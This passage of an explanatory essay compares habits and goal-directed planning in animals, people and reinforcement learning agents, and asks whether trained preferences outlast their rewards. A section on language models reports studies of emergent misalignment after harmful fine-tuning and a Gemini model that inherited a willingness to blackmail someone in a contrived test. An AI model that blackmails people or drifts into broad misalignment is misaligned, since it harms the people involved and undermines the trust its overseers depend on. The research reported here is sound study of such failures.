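| Press pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press keys to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per picture |
| Press keys for snacks (New York) | 64 | about 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
| Press keys for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | about 2,100 or 11,400 presses |

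All five experiments failed to show that longer training makes people's responses less flexible. In the first, the researchers disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, and people cut their responses to the signal for that wrist by 74%, compared with 2% for the other. Longer training made no significant difference. The two snack experiments copied Tricomi's procedure closely, and their data were about four times as probable if training length had no effect on flexibility as if it had one. People still pressed somewhat for the snack they were tired of, but extra practice did not make them press more.

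Two later teams repeated the snack experiment, one at several sites and the other in a brain scanner, as in the original. Neither found an effect of training length. Both found that most people barely adjusted even after one day, and suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that more training makes no difference. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. In their version with money, 107 people trained for one day or three, and training length again had no effect on average. But 40 of the 52 people who trained for three days were in the group that clearly adjusted, compared with 31 of the 55 who trained for one. If habits were already at full strength after one day, two more days should not have made people more flexible.

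They also reanalysed the data from the two earlier teams. People whose liking for the snack had fallen least tended to change their pressing least, but the correlations were only 0.20 and 0.28. Failed devaluation therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the apparent habits in those experiments.

People may form habits that they can usually override. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people fell back on old responses when forced to respond very quickly, but responded correctly when they had longer to prepare. A devaluation test without time pressure could miss such a habit. An experimenter could put similar pressure on an artificial agent by limiting how much it computes before each move.

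### People who plan more

How people learn may predict whether they form habits better than how long they practise. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) had 90 people play a pair of two-step games at once, one for gold coins and one for silver. Each coin was worth 25 cents and each choice cost 1 cent. After 200 trials, the researchers announced that the container for one colour was full, so more coins of that colour would earn nothing. They then gave each person ten more trials of each game without showing the results. Someone playing for money should stop paying to try for the worthless coins.

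Many people either stopped completely or carried on as before. Those who had relied more on planning in the first 200 trials were more likely to stop, while the measure of model-free learning did not predict who stopped. When given four seconds to grab coins from the screen, people took an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones, so most had understood the change.

The players could have solved this test from the instructions alone, because the colour of the screen's border showed which coin was on offer. In a second experiment with 95 people, one option usually led to gold and the other to silver, so players had to know where each option led to avoid the worthless coin. Before the test, the researchers made the coin they were about to devalue pay off 90% of the time and the other coin 10% of the time, which led people to choose the option for the first coin on 72% of trials.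 People who planned more were again more likely to switch away from that option once its coin was worthless.

The paper's title is stronger than its evidence, because the study did not vary how much people planned. Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues (2016), in *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions*, gave 28 people separate tests of planning and devaluation and found only a modest correlation, which general abilities such as visual short-term memory seemed to partly explain. They also found no link between model-free learning and habits. This fits poorly with the theory that habits are stored values, and better with Miller's account, in which repetition alone strengthens habits.

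### Plans inside a network without a planner

Unlike people in laboratory experiments, a network trained by policy gradient starts without a planner, so it can plan only if training builds one from ordinary network parts. The best evidence that this can happen comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

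In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, using an update similar to REINFORCE. The network had no model of the game and no search procedure. It solved 99% of the levels in a test set, compared with 84% for a network designed to simulate future moves, and it solved considerably more levels when given extra time before its first move. But they defined planning by behaviour, so someone who thinks the agent repeats what worked could reply that the network had learned a very large set of good responses.

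In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of the same type. Each of its three layers had 32 activations for every square of an 8-by-8 board. From these activations, the researchers tried to predict whether the agent would later push a box off a given square and, if so, whether it would push the box up, down, left or right. They also tried to predict whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which direction.

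They made these predictions with linear probes. A probe gives each answer k a score

wₖ · h,

where h is the list of 32 activations at the square and wₖ is a list of 32 weights fitted to recorded games. The highest score gives the prediction. A probe this simple cannot do much planning of its own. Probes that read the network did far better than probes that read the board directly, so the network had already worked out a good deal about its future pushes.

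The predictions for all the squares usually combined into connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and replaced some that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate as the network kept computing.

The network might have contained these plans without using them, so Bush and colleagues edited them. Adding wₖ to the activations changes the score for answer k to

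wₖ · (h + wₖ) = wₖ · h + |wₖ|²,

which is always higher than before. In 200 levels, the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short path and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long path 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. Similar edits to a box's route worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1%. Editing box routes in the first layer was less reliable, at 56.2% against 31.5%.

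Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how such a network builds its plans. They could read the plans without probes because many individual channels each record movement in one direction. Erasing what 59 such channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The weights between channels extend a route one square at a time in the direction of each move, so they contain part of a model of what moves do. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and remove it.

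The network represents where its pushes will lead and acts on that, so a simple link between situation and response cannot explain these results. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They also found a small difference between its goal and its reward. Training subtracted 0.1 from the agent's reward for every step, but the values along a route do not depend on its length. The network still usually chooses short routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target.

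Planning a route is only one part of goal-directed behaviour. These experiments changed routes and obstacles but never made a target worthless. The network starts building a route whenever it detects a target, so it might plan just as skilfully to reach targets that no longer mattered.

Training also seems to affect these networks differently from how it affects rats. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), extra thinking time began to help within the first 70 million training steps. The benefit then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones. The decline on medium levels could mean that stored responses were replacing planning there, as in an overtrained rat, or that the network had become good enough at those levels to need no extra time.

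Sokoban requires planning ahead, and the network's layers are laid out like the board, which probably makes planning easier to learn. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they still consider it an open question whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment can learn to plan. An agent foraging for food in plain view has much less need to plan.

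### Learning with fixed weights

An agent trained on a survival reward can adapt while its weights stay fixed, like the forager with a memory. Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, trained an agent with a single internal variable, energy, whose set point is 0. The agent dies if its energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. At every step it loses 0.05 energy and can either rest or try one of three food sources. Only one source has food at any time, and trying it has a 90% chance of giving a meal worth 0.12 energy. The food has a 1% chance of moving at each step.

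An agent that starts with energy at 0 and finds no food dies after about 20 steps. Eating at every opportunity is just as dangerous, because energy then rises by an average of 0.058 per step and passes 1 after about 17 steps. To reach the limit of 2,000 steps, the agent has to follow the food through about 20 moves and rest between meals.

Yoshida gave the network a memory and two inputs, the agent's energy and its previous action. When tested with fixed weights, the agent followed the food from source to source. A version without the previous action as an input survived only when the food happened to stay in one place. The network sets only the probabilities of the actions, so without that input it had no record of which source the agent had just tried.

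The agent has to decide when to give up on a source, because even the right one fails one time in ten. Suppose it has just eaten. If its next try fails, the chance that the food has moved is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.09.

After two failures the chance is about 53%, but staying is still the best choice because the remaining 47% is higher than the chance for either other source. After three failures it is 92%, and the agent should switch. A network that did this would in effect keep an estimate of where the food is, but like Akam and colleagues' second agent, it would not need to look ahead.

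Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, expect mortal agents to develop implicit world models, and with them motives such as curiosity. They assume that the most basic goal of a living thing is to avoid death, which means keeping its internal state within limits. They note that networks with a memory can learn to learn if they receive observations, their last action and their last reward. Earlier networks of this kind behaved as if they were planning, although their training was entirely model-free. A homeostatic agent gets similar information from its senses, its own movements and its internal state.

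This proposal has no experiment of its own. Yoshida's later results support the part about learning to learn, but that task has only one step between choice and meal, so it cannot show whether the agent models longer chains of events. Mortality may not be essential for planning, since the Sokoban networks learned to plan without bodies to maintain. A survival reward can still make a world model useful, because an agent that starves within 20 steps benefits greatly from knowing where food is.

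### A valid devaluation test for the forager

Feeding the forager until it is full is a poor test if it can sense its own energy. Suppose its designer gives it a reward of 1 for a berry when it is hungry and −0.2 when it is full. Its tendency to approach a berry bush depends on

x = uH + vF,

where H is 1 when it is hungry and 0 when it is full, and F is the reverse. REINFORCE raises u, because approaching pays when the forager is hungry, and lowers v. Once u is 4.6 and v is −4.6, it approaches the bush 99% of the time when hungry and 1% of the time when full.

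Neither weight contains information about what a berry does, yet this forager would seem to pass a devaluation test. Letting it eat its fill of only one food doesn't solve the problem if it senses each nutrient's level separately, because it could have learned a response for every combination of levels. The lever-pressing rats, by contrast, had trained while hungry, so training had not taught them what to do at the lever when full.

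Poison can raise the same problem with Yoshida's agent. If a food source began to lower the agent's energy, it would probably leave that source. But during training, falling energy meant that the food had moved, so leaving would be a trained response.

Poisoning therefore works as a test only if training never covered anything like it. Suppose two paths of equal length leave the forager's starting square. Red leaves mark the path to the berries, white stones mark the path to the roots, and a bend in each path hides the food. During training, food is always nourishing and only thorns do damage. We then move the forager to a separate pen without leaves or stones, where the berries give no energy and do as much damage as thorns, and keep it there until it refuses them. The forager must be able to learn that the berries are now harmful, either through changes to its weights or through a memory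 that lasts into the test, because otherwise we couldn't conclude anything from its failure to adjust.

Before the test, the experimenter repairs the damage, since damage is also an input and could trigger a stored response, and sets energy to a medium level. The forager returns to the start with learning off and both foods removed, and only its first choice counts. The leaves keep their stored value because there were none in the pen. To choose the stones for the right reason, the forager has to connect the leaves with berries and the berries with harm.

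Poisoning might also make the forager wary of everything. To check for this, the experimenter gives a second copy the same treatment with poisoned roots and compares how likely each copy is to follow the leaves. The experimenter can read these probabilities directly from the network. Copies of one network count as a single subject, so the experimenter should repeat the test on networks trained from different random starting weights. Testing copies saved at different stages of training would show whether longer training makes the forager less flexible.

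Two variations help separate the four views. In the first, the forager learns that the reward process still rewards eating poisoned berries and does not count the damage. This version needs an agent that can find out how its reward works, which the simple forager cannot do. In the second, nothing is poisoned and only the berries are available, but a new kind of wall blocks the usual way to the leaves.

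| What guides the forager | First choice if poison lowers reward | First choice if it does not | When a wall blocks the usual way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored responses | Leaves | Leaves | Keeps trying the usual way |
| Red leaves as a goal | Leaves | Leaves | Finds another way |
| Energy and an undamaged body | Stones | Stones | Finds another way |
| Reward | Stones | Leaves | Finds another way |

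The habit view predicts the first row, and the view that survival rewards create needs and wants predicts the third. The view that training gives the agent its own goals allows either the second or the third row, depending on which goal formed. The poison test alone cannot distinguish a habit from an attraction to leaves, so the wall is necessary.

A forager that mixes planning with stored values makes the result depend on how good the two foods were in training. Suppose each food is two steps away, g = 0.9, and berries paid 1 and roots 0.9. The stored values of the two paths are then 0.9 and 0.81. After the poisoning, a planner values the leaf path at 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45. If planning has weight w, the leaf path is worth

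−0.45w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 1.35w,

and the forager switches to the stones once w is above 0.07. If roots had paid only 0.2, the stone path would be worth 0.18, and the forager would switch only if w were above 0.53. Foods of nearly equal value are therefore best for detecting any planning at all, and a large difference is better for finding out whether planning outweighs habit.

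## Do preferences outlast the reward that formed them?

An agent keeps both its habits and its goals when its learning is switched off, as in the poison test, so persistence is more informative in an agent that keeps learning. The designer can remove that agent's reward, so that no action is rewarded more than any other, or replace it with a reward for something else.

### Withdrawing the reward

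If a designer withdraws a food reward by removing the berries, a forager that plans will stop visiting the bush because it no longer expects to find any there. The forager may still prefer berries to everything else and go straight to the next ones it sees. To test the preference, the designer has to leave the berries in place and stop rewarding the forager for eating them. For example, if the berries on the left of a fork gave a reward of 1 and the right-hand path gave 0, both paths would now give 0.

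A forager that stores values soon loses its preference once the reward stops. Suppose it goes left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), where y is five times the difference between the stored values of the left and right paths. At first the values are 1 and 0, and it goes left 99.3% of the time. With a step size of 0.1, each unrewarded trip reduces the left path's value by a tenth. After 10 such trips the value is 0.35 and the forager goes left 85% of the time. After 30 it is 0.04 and the forager goes left 55% of the time, close to indifference. The forager would also become nearly indifferent if both paths gave a reward of 0.3, because both values would approach 0.3. But it corrects only the values of places it visits, so it can keep an outdated estimate of a place it avoids.

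A policy-gradient forager stores only the weight x, which sets its probability p of going left. If both paths pay the same amount, c, going left changes x by ac(1 − p) and going right changes it by −acp. The average change is

p × ac(1 − p) − (1 − p) × acp = 0.

When c is 0, every update is 0 and x never moves. When c is 1, each choice moves x, but the changes cancel on average. At p = 0.99 and a = 0.1, 99 trips to the left raise x by 0.001 each, and one trip to the right lowers it by 0.099. The forager's tendency to go left therefore drifts at random. Subtracting a baseline from the reward keeps the average change at zero, because it lowers the reward for both paths by the same amount.

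After the reward is withdrawn, a PPO agent's value estimate can fall towards 0 while its policy still takes the forager left. An experimenter who relied on the value estimate would conclude that the preference had gone, even though the forager's behaviour would suggest that it was as strong as ever.

If eating stops earning reward but the forager's energy still runs down, the value learner becomes indifferent to berries and may well starve within reach of them. The policy-gradient forager keeps eating, but only because nothing in its training weakens its old response.

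A penalty for effort does weaken the preference. If the left path carries an effort penalty of 0.01, the average change in x becomes −0.01ap(1 − p). With a step size of a = 0.1, the forager then needs about 95,000 choices to drop from going left 99% of the time to 90%, a hundred times as many as if the full reward of 1 had moved to the right.

Many training methods also reward randomness, to keep the agent exploring. They add a bonus of τ times the entropy of the agent's choice, which for two options is

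h = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Entropy is highest at p = 0.5. Its slope with respect to p is ln((1 − p)/p), which equals −x, and a small change in x changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. If left pays d more than right, the average change in x is therefore

ap(1 − p)(d − τx).

While d is 1, x settles at 1/τ. When the reward disappears, d is 0 and only the −τx term is left, so x shrinks towards 0 and the forager ends up indifferent, like the value learner. This may take a very long time. With τ = 0.01, a drop from 99% to 90% takes about 26,000 choices.

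### Mazes with one goal after another

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, Jason Brown and Edward Young tested what remains of an agent's old goal after training on a new one.

Brown and Young trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes that changed every episode. Each maze contained one object, such as a red cross, and reaching it gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. Each step that didn't reach the object carried a penalty of 0.1. Three colours and four shapes made 12 possible goals, and they trained one agent on each for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of these agents for another 3 million steps, each on one of the eight red or black goals. This produced 96 agents with two stages of training, or 108 agents including the original 12.

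In each test maze, the researchers placed two objects and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used 24 objects, including some in a new colour, green, and some in two new shapes. Each agent saw each of the 276 possible pairs in 100 mazes. None of the 108 agents had seen two objects at once before the tests, so training had not taught them how to choose between two.

The agents' choices were still orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores predicted how often the agent would choose one object over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This figure leaves out near-ties and covers a larger group of almost 300 agents, many of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. By the usual definition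 the agents had preferences, although a stored tendency to approach anything red could also produce a consistent ranking.

Agents kept values from the first stage through the second. An agent that learned to find blue diamonds and then crosses valued crosses, but still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. To check that this preference came from the first stage, Brown and Young compared agents whose histories differed only in one feature of the first goal. At the end, agents valued that feature much more highly if their first goal had included it, even though their second goal did not.

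When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more than if it had appeared only in the second goal. They also valued the new feature less. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, and it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

An agent that chose whatever it believed would be rewarded should have favoured its most recent goal. These agents' behaviour shows that an agent can fully learn a new reward without losing the preferences it formed under an old one. It is not evidence against reward-seeking in more capable systems, because these agents had no way to represent the reward process.

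### A worked model of what is left over

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training follows the gradient of reward plus an entropy bonus. As at the fork, the value of the goal settles at 1/τ.

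In the simplest version, every feature is equally easy to learn, all values start at 0, and the target value is 1. Training on a goal brings its value to 1 and splits the change equally between its colour and its shape.

| After training on | Red | Black | Cross | Value of a red cross | Value of a black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.0 |

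Before the second stage, the black cross is already worth 0.5 because it is a cross. The remaining gap is 0.5, so black and cross gain 0.25 each. Cross ends up at 0.75 and black at 0.25, whereas the second stage alone would have given each 0.5. Red keeps its value because it is absent from the second stage. The agent therefore still values the red cross more than the black one, although its latest reward came only from black crosses.

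Reversing the order of the goals reverses the preference. If the goals share no features, such as a red cross and a blue diamond, all four features end at 0.5 whichever goal comes first. Brown and Young's agents likewise showed strong order effects only when the goals shared a feature.

Geometrically, the sets of feature values that make a goal worth 1 form a flat surface, and training moves the agent to the nearest point on it, so the agent changes no more than the new reward requires. Alternating many times between red and black crosses would bring the agent to a point on both surfaces, with red and black each at 1/3 and cross at 2/3. Both crosses would then be worth 1, and the effect of the original order would be gone.

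Brown and Young liken their model to the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, which predicts that an animal will learn little about a tone if the tone first appears with a light that already signals food. The tone adds little to what the animal can predict from the light, just as black adds little to what the agent can predict from the cross shape.

Real networks learn some features more easily than others. In the fitted version of the model, training on a black cross gives about 87% of the gain to the cross shape and 13% to black, which is also the colour of the maze walls. A designer who used this training to make an agent seek black things would mostly get one that sought crosses.

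Using the same 57 fitted parameters for every agent, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. Accuracy was 87.1% for a version that ignored the order of training and 77.3% for one that used only the last goal. The early goal therefore affects preferences substantially, but its position in the sequence adds only a little on average.

Brown and Young's experiment was limited to one random seed per agent, one network design, one algorithm and one kind of maze, and no agent had more than two stages. They did not test learners that choose by stored action values, which could lose old preferences faster.

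A more important limit on the evidence for persistence is that the old goal was absent during the second stage, so an agent that still liked red crosses never met an unrewarded one. We can use the model to work out what would happen if it did. Suppose the agent has learned to value red crosses and now trains in mazes that contain a rewarded black cross and an unrewarded red one. At the start it chooses the red cross 51% of the time, the black cross 31% and neither 19%. In the first update, the red cross loses about 0.73 in value for every 1 that the black cross gains. By the time training settles, the black cross has to be worth at least 1 more than the red cross, so the old preference reverses.

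In the same mazes, a designer could easily fail to withdraw a reward. Suppose the designer removed the reward of 1 for reaching the object but left the other rules alone. With Brown and Young's discount factor of 0.95, wandering for all 200 steps would incur a total discounted penalty of 2.0, while reaching the object in five steps would incur only 0.37, because it ends the episode. The agent would still do better by seeking out the object, and an observer might mistake this for a preference that had outlived its reward.

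### Networks that stiffen and networks that forget

Neural networks can also retain early lessons because they have become worse at learning. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experiences in a way that damages later learning. In one experiment, training an agent too heavily on its first interactions could ruin the rest of its learning. Another experiment showed that such an agent still collected data good enough to learn from, but could not make use of it.

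Researchers have since looked for measurable causes of plasticity loss, the decline in a network's capacity to change in response to new data. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that recent work has moved away from early overfitting as an explanation. It points instead to dead neurons, which no longer respond to any input, weights that grow too large, and a collapse in the variety of features the network represents. One remedy is to reset some of the weights.

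A network that has lost its plasticity may keep an old preference even when the new reward punishes it, which would look like strong attachment. To check for lost plasticity, an experimenter could train a freshly initialised network on the same new data. If the fresh network learns the new task and the old one does not, the old network's persistence probably reflects an inability to learn.

Loss of plasticity is probably not the main cause of the results in Brown and Young's mazes, though they describe the results as consistent with it. Performance often fell when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, so the networks could still learn. The simple model has no neurons to die, yet it reproduces both the survival of old values and the weak learning of new ones. Gradient starvation, a related effect that they also mention, is a closer match. In gradient starvation, when some features are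 already enough to get the reward, little error remains for learning others. The forager is slowed further because a policy-gradient learner changes its choices very slowly once they are nearly certain.

Catastrophic forgetting, by contrast, can damage an old skill or preference when a network is trained on a new task, even an unrelated one, because the network uses the same weights for many purposes. Unlike extinction, it does not require the agent to repeat the old response without reward.

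The maze agents show a mild form of this interference. In the fitted model, training on one shape lowers the values of some others. If all values start at 0, training on a red cross raises the value of the cross shape to 0.97 and the value of red to 0.47. Training next on a black ring, with no crosses or red objects present, lowers the cross value to 0.65 and raises the red value to 0.64. The equal-weight version predicts neither change because it treats features as completely separate.

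How long a preference lasts therefore depends partly on what else the agent has to learn. A forager that moved to a world without berries might lose its taste for them if the new tasks changed the weights behind that taste, and keep it if they used other weights. Occasional practice with berries would help protect the preference, but only if eating them still earned a reward.

### Beneficial traits under harmful training

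Developers train language models in several stages and want good behaviour from one stage to survive the next. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and used a language model to generate conversations that put each trait under pressure in fields such as medicine, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for scoring the answer.

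These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data for one model. A baseline model received the same amount of training on standard data only. The trait-trained model scored higher on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and helpfulness. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the gains did not appear. The gains therefore came from the reward, not the subject matter.

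The researchers then tried to undo the training. They began with prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, such as a source of bad medical advice. Across five health and mental health tests, the baseline model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful medical advice helped both models by about the same amount, so the trait-trained model had not simply become less responsive to instructions. But prompts don't change a model's weights, so these results don't show whether a preference would survive further training.

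To test further learning, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

| Test | Fall in score without earlier reinforcement learning | Fall in score after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
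| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as readily as the other model, but its behaviour changed much less in other areas. As in the mazes, the new training had its largest effect on the behaviour it directly rewarded or demonstrated, and older behaviour survived better elsewhere.

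The comparison does not show that the traits themselves were responsible, because the other model in this test had received no reinforcement learning. The baseline in the earlier tests had received as much as the trait-trained model. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might entrench a model's existing behaviour. They would need to put the standard baseline through the same harmful fine-tuning to separate the two explanations.

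An earlier experiment somewhat supports the idea that previous training can protect a model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward its o3-mini model for giving incorrect information or writing insecure code. The model became misaligned more broadly, and the effect was strongest in a version that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Some effect of the refusal training apparently persisted despite the later reward.

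In December 2026, Samyani and Jozdien reported a partial replication in *Beneficial Trait RL*. They used open models, and they used their own training data because OpenAI had not released its data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, for 100 steps, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 prompts at every step. The model improved on traits in fields it had not trained on and on general alignment tests, and it resisted harmful character prompts better. Results were much weaker on two other models, from the Nemotron and Inkling families. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models have less room to improve. This persistence may therefore depend heavily on the model and the quality of the training data.

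None of these experiments rewarded a trait, then removed the reward and let learning continue without a replacement. They also measured how well models behaved, which is weaker evidence of a preference than the maze results, where a single ranking predicted choices between new pairs.

Behaviour can pass to a model that never received the original reward. Developers often train a new model to imitate answers written by an older one, a method called supervised fine-tuning. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had received only this kind of training after its initial training on text. They traced two of its odd traits, confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived scenario, largely to the older model that had written the answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing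 that model's answers with those of a different model removed both traits, but deleting the same prompts from the training data did not. They did not establish that reward had created the traits in the older model. But they note that if developers can instil a behaviour in one model, for instance through reinforcement learning, it becomes easier to pass on to later ones.

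## What do penalties for damage teach?

A forager that likes berries keeps eating them, so its reward keeps confirming or correcting what it has learned. But once it has learned to walk around thorns, it no longer receives the penalty that taught it to, and it may keep avoiding even soft imitations of them.

Psychologists faced this puzzle when they studied how animals learn to avoid harm. In a typical experiment, a tone warns a rat that a shock will follow unless it moves to the other side of its box. According to the review *Avoidance learning*, early psychologists regarded the move as a conditioned reflex, like the salivation of Pavlov's dogs. But the move prevents the shock, while the dogs' salivation had no effect on whether food arrived. It is also hard to see how the absence of a shock could reward the rat, because shocks are absent nearly all the time.

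### Fear, relief and stored responses

Two-factor theory, which the psychologist O. H. Mowrer developed in the 1940s and 1950s, combines two kinds of learning. On this theory, the rat first learns to fear the tone because shocks follow it. It then learns whatever action ends the tone, because the resulting drop in fear rewards that action.

Lloyd and Dayan (2016), in *Safety out of control*, point out that the theory fits well with actor-critic learning. In this method, a critic learns the values of situations, an actor learns which actions to take, and both learn from the temporal-difference error. Suppose a shock counts as −1, the safe side of the box has a value of 0, the critic's step size is 0.5, and there is no discounting. After two shocks, the tone has a value of −0.75. If the rat now jumps to the safe side in time, the error is

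0 + 0 − (−0.75) = 0.75.

The result was better than the critic predicted, so the actor becomes more likely to jump, although the rat has received nothing.

The same error also raises the critic's value for the tone, to −0.375 after the first jump, −0.19 after the second, and then toward 0. In the original theory, jumping should fade along with the fear that drives it, but in the actor-critic version, the actor stores the tendency to jump separately. Each successful jump strengthens this tendency, though by less than the one before. As the tone's value approaches 0, so does the error, and the tendency levels off instead of fading.

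Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne found the best-known example of such persistence in the early 1950s. Their dogs learned to jump a barrier when a signal warned of a severe shock, and kept jumping for hundreds of trials after the shocks had ended. In *Punishment* (1964), Solomon reports that many dogs learned to avoid shocks by jumping within 5 to 15 trials. Dogs that had to flex a forepaw instead needed about 200 to 600 trials, and that response also disappeared faster.

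Solomon's explanation is that a shock makes a dog flex its paw automatically, so the dog has little chance to learn flexing as a deliberate act. In a similar experiment with rats, the flexing response repeatedly weakened after successful avoidance and revived after a few more shocks, and the rats never avoided more than 30% of the shocks. Two-factor theory predicts this pattern if a response depends directly on fear.

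Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary* notes that the strength of avoidance does not match how afraid an animal looks. Defenders of two-factor theory reply that fear is an internal state or expectation that need not be visible. But avoidance can continue without any such expectation in the actor-critic agent, which keeps jumping after its critic has stopped giving the tone a negative value.

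Some avoidance does depend on how bad the animal expects the outcome to be. Lloyd and Dayan describe a version of the devaluation test in which experimenters paired shocks with painkillers such as morphine. Afterwards, the rats made fewer avoidance responses, so they were not simply repeating a stored response. Similarly, the people who pressed pedals to avoid shocks mostly stopped when researchers disconnected the electrodes.

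Solomon reports that when an animal is punished for avoidance with the same kind of shock that originally taught the response, it often responds more strongly at first. Rats that had learned to run from a shock gave up running sooner when the experimenter punished them with a loud horn instead. In the simple actor-critic agent, by contrast, a new penalty for jumping would make the error negative, and the agent would soon stop jumping.

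Lloyd and Dayan also criticise actor-critic accounts for neglecting innate defences. Animals often learn quickly to avoid harm because the required action is one they already take when threatened, such as fleeing. An untrained network has no such responses, so it may take damage many times before it learns to avoid it.

### Networks that forget a danger

Catastrophic forgetting can also erase what a neural network has learned about a danger. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studied this problem in deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward from each possible action. Such a network usually trains on a store of recent experience. As the agent gets better at avoiding disasters, they make up less and less of the store. The network then forgets them, and the agent starts running into them again. A larger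 penalty doesn't solve the problem, because it disappears from the store along with the disasters.

The simplest example is a player on a hill that slopes up to the right. The player's position is a number between 0 and 1, which is also the reward at each turn. Going past either end means falling off. The simple rule of going left above a certain point and right below it solves the game. The network quickly learned to avoid the edges, but with more training it began always going right. Reward rises steadily towards the right-hand edge, so only the memory of falling gives the agent a reason to stop.

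Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability that a catastrophe is only a few steps away. It has one store of states that came shortly before catastrophes and another of safe states, and it trains on equal numbers from each. Catastrophes therefore remain half of its lessons however rare they become. The agent lowers its estimate of an action's value by

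f × F,

where F is the predicted probability of catastrophe and f is the fear factor, which sets how much fear counts. On the hill f was 40, so a 10% chance of catastrophe cost 4 points, when a turn could earn at most 1. Every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

Simply replaying past catastrophes more often did not improve on the standard network, so the early warning seems to have been essential. When the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, a warning only five moves before the pole fell came too late, and Lipton and colleagues had to extend it to 20 moves.

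A fear penalty provably reduces the agent's average reward only slightly if the best policy is rarely in a danger zone. When each reward is between 0 and 1 and the fear model is accurate, the average loss is at most f × e, where f is the size of the penalty and e is the probability that the best policy is in a danger zone. With f = 40 and e = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04. With e = 0.05, the limit is 2, but the average reward can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A fearful agent could then avoid rewarding work because it is near a hazard.

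*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) also treats fear as potentially useful to a reinforcement learning agent. It discusses how the brain recalls past encounters to judge a danger, and how the frontal lobe inhibits fear. An agent with a fear model may need a similar way to inhibit fear, because a model designed never to forget a danger can also retain false alarms.

### Aversions that experience never corrects

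In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Jerker Denrell and James March named the hot-stove effect after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. A learner that stops trying something after a bad experience also stops getting the information that might change its mind.

Suppose a berry patch gives a reward of +2 on 80% of visits and −3 on the other 20%, when the forager hits hidden thorns. The average reward is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0, while a safe patch always gives 0.5. A forager that abandons the berry patch after a bad first visit never learns that it is twice as good as the safe one on average. One in five such foragers will hit thorns on the first visit and form a lasting, mistaken aversion to the patch.

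Averaging over several visits may not help. Suppose the forager keeps a running average for the berry patch and stops returning once the average falls below 0.5.

| Visits so far | Average | Share of foragers that leave at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | −3 | 20% |
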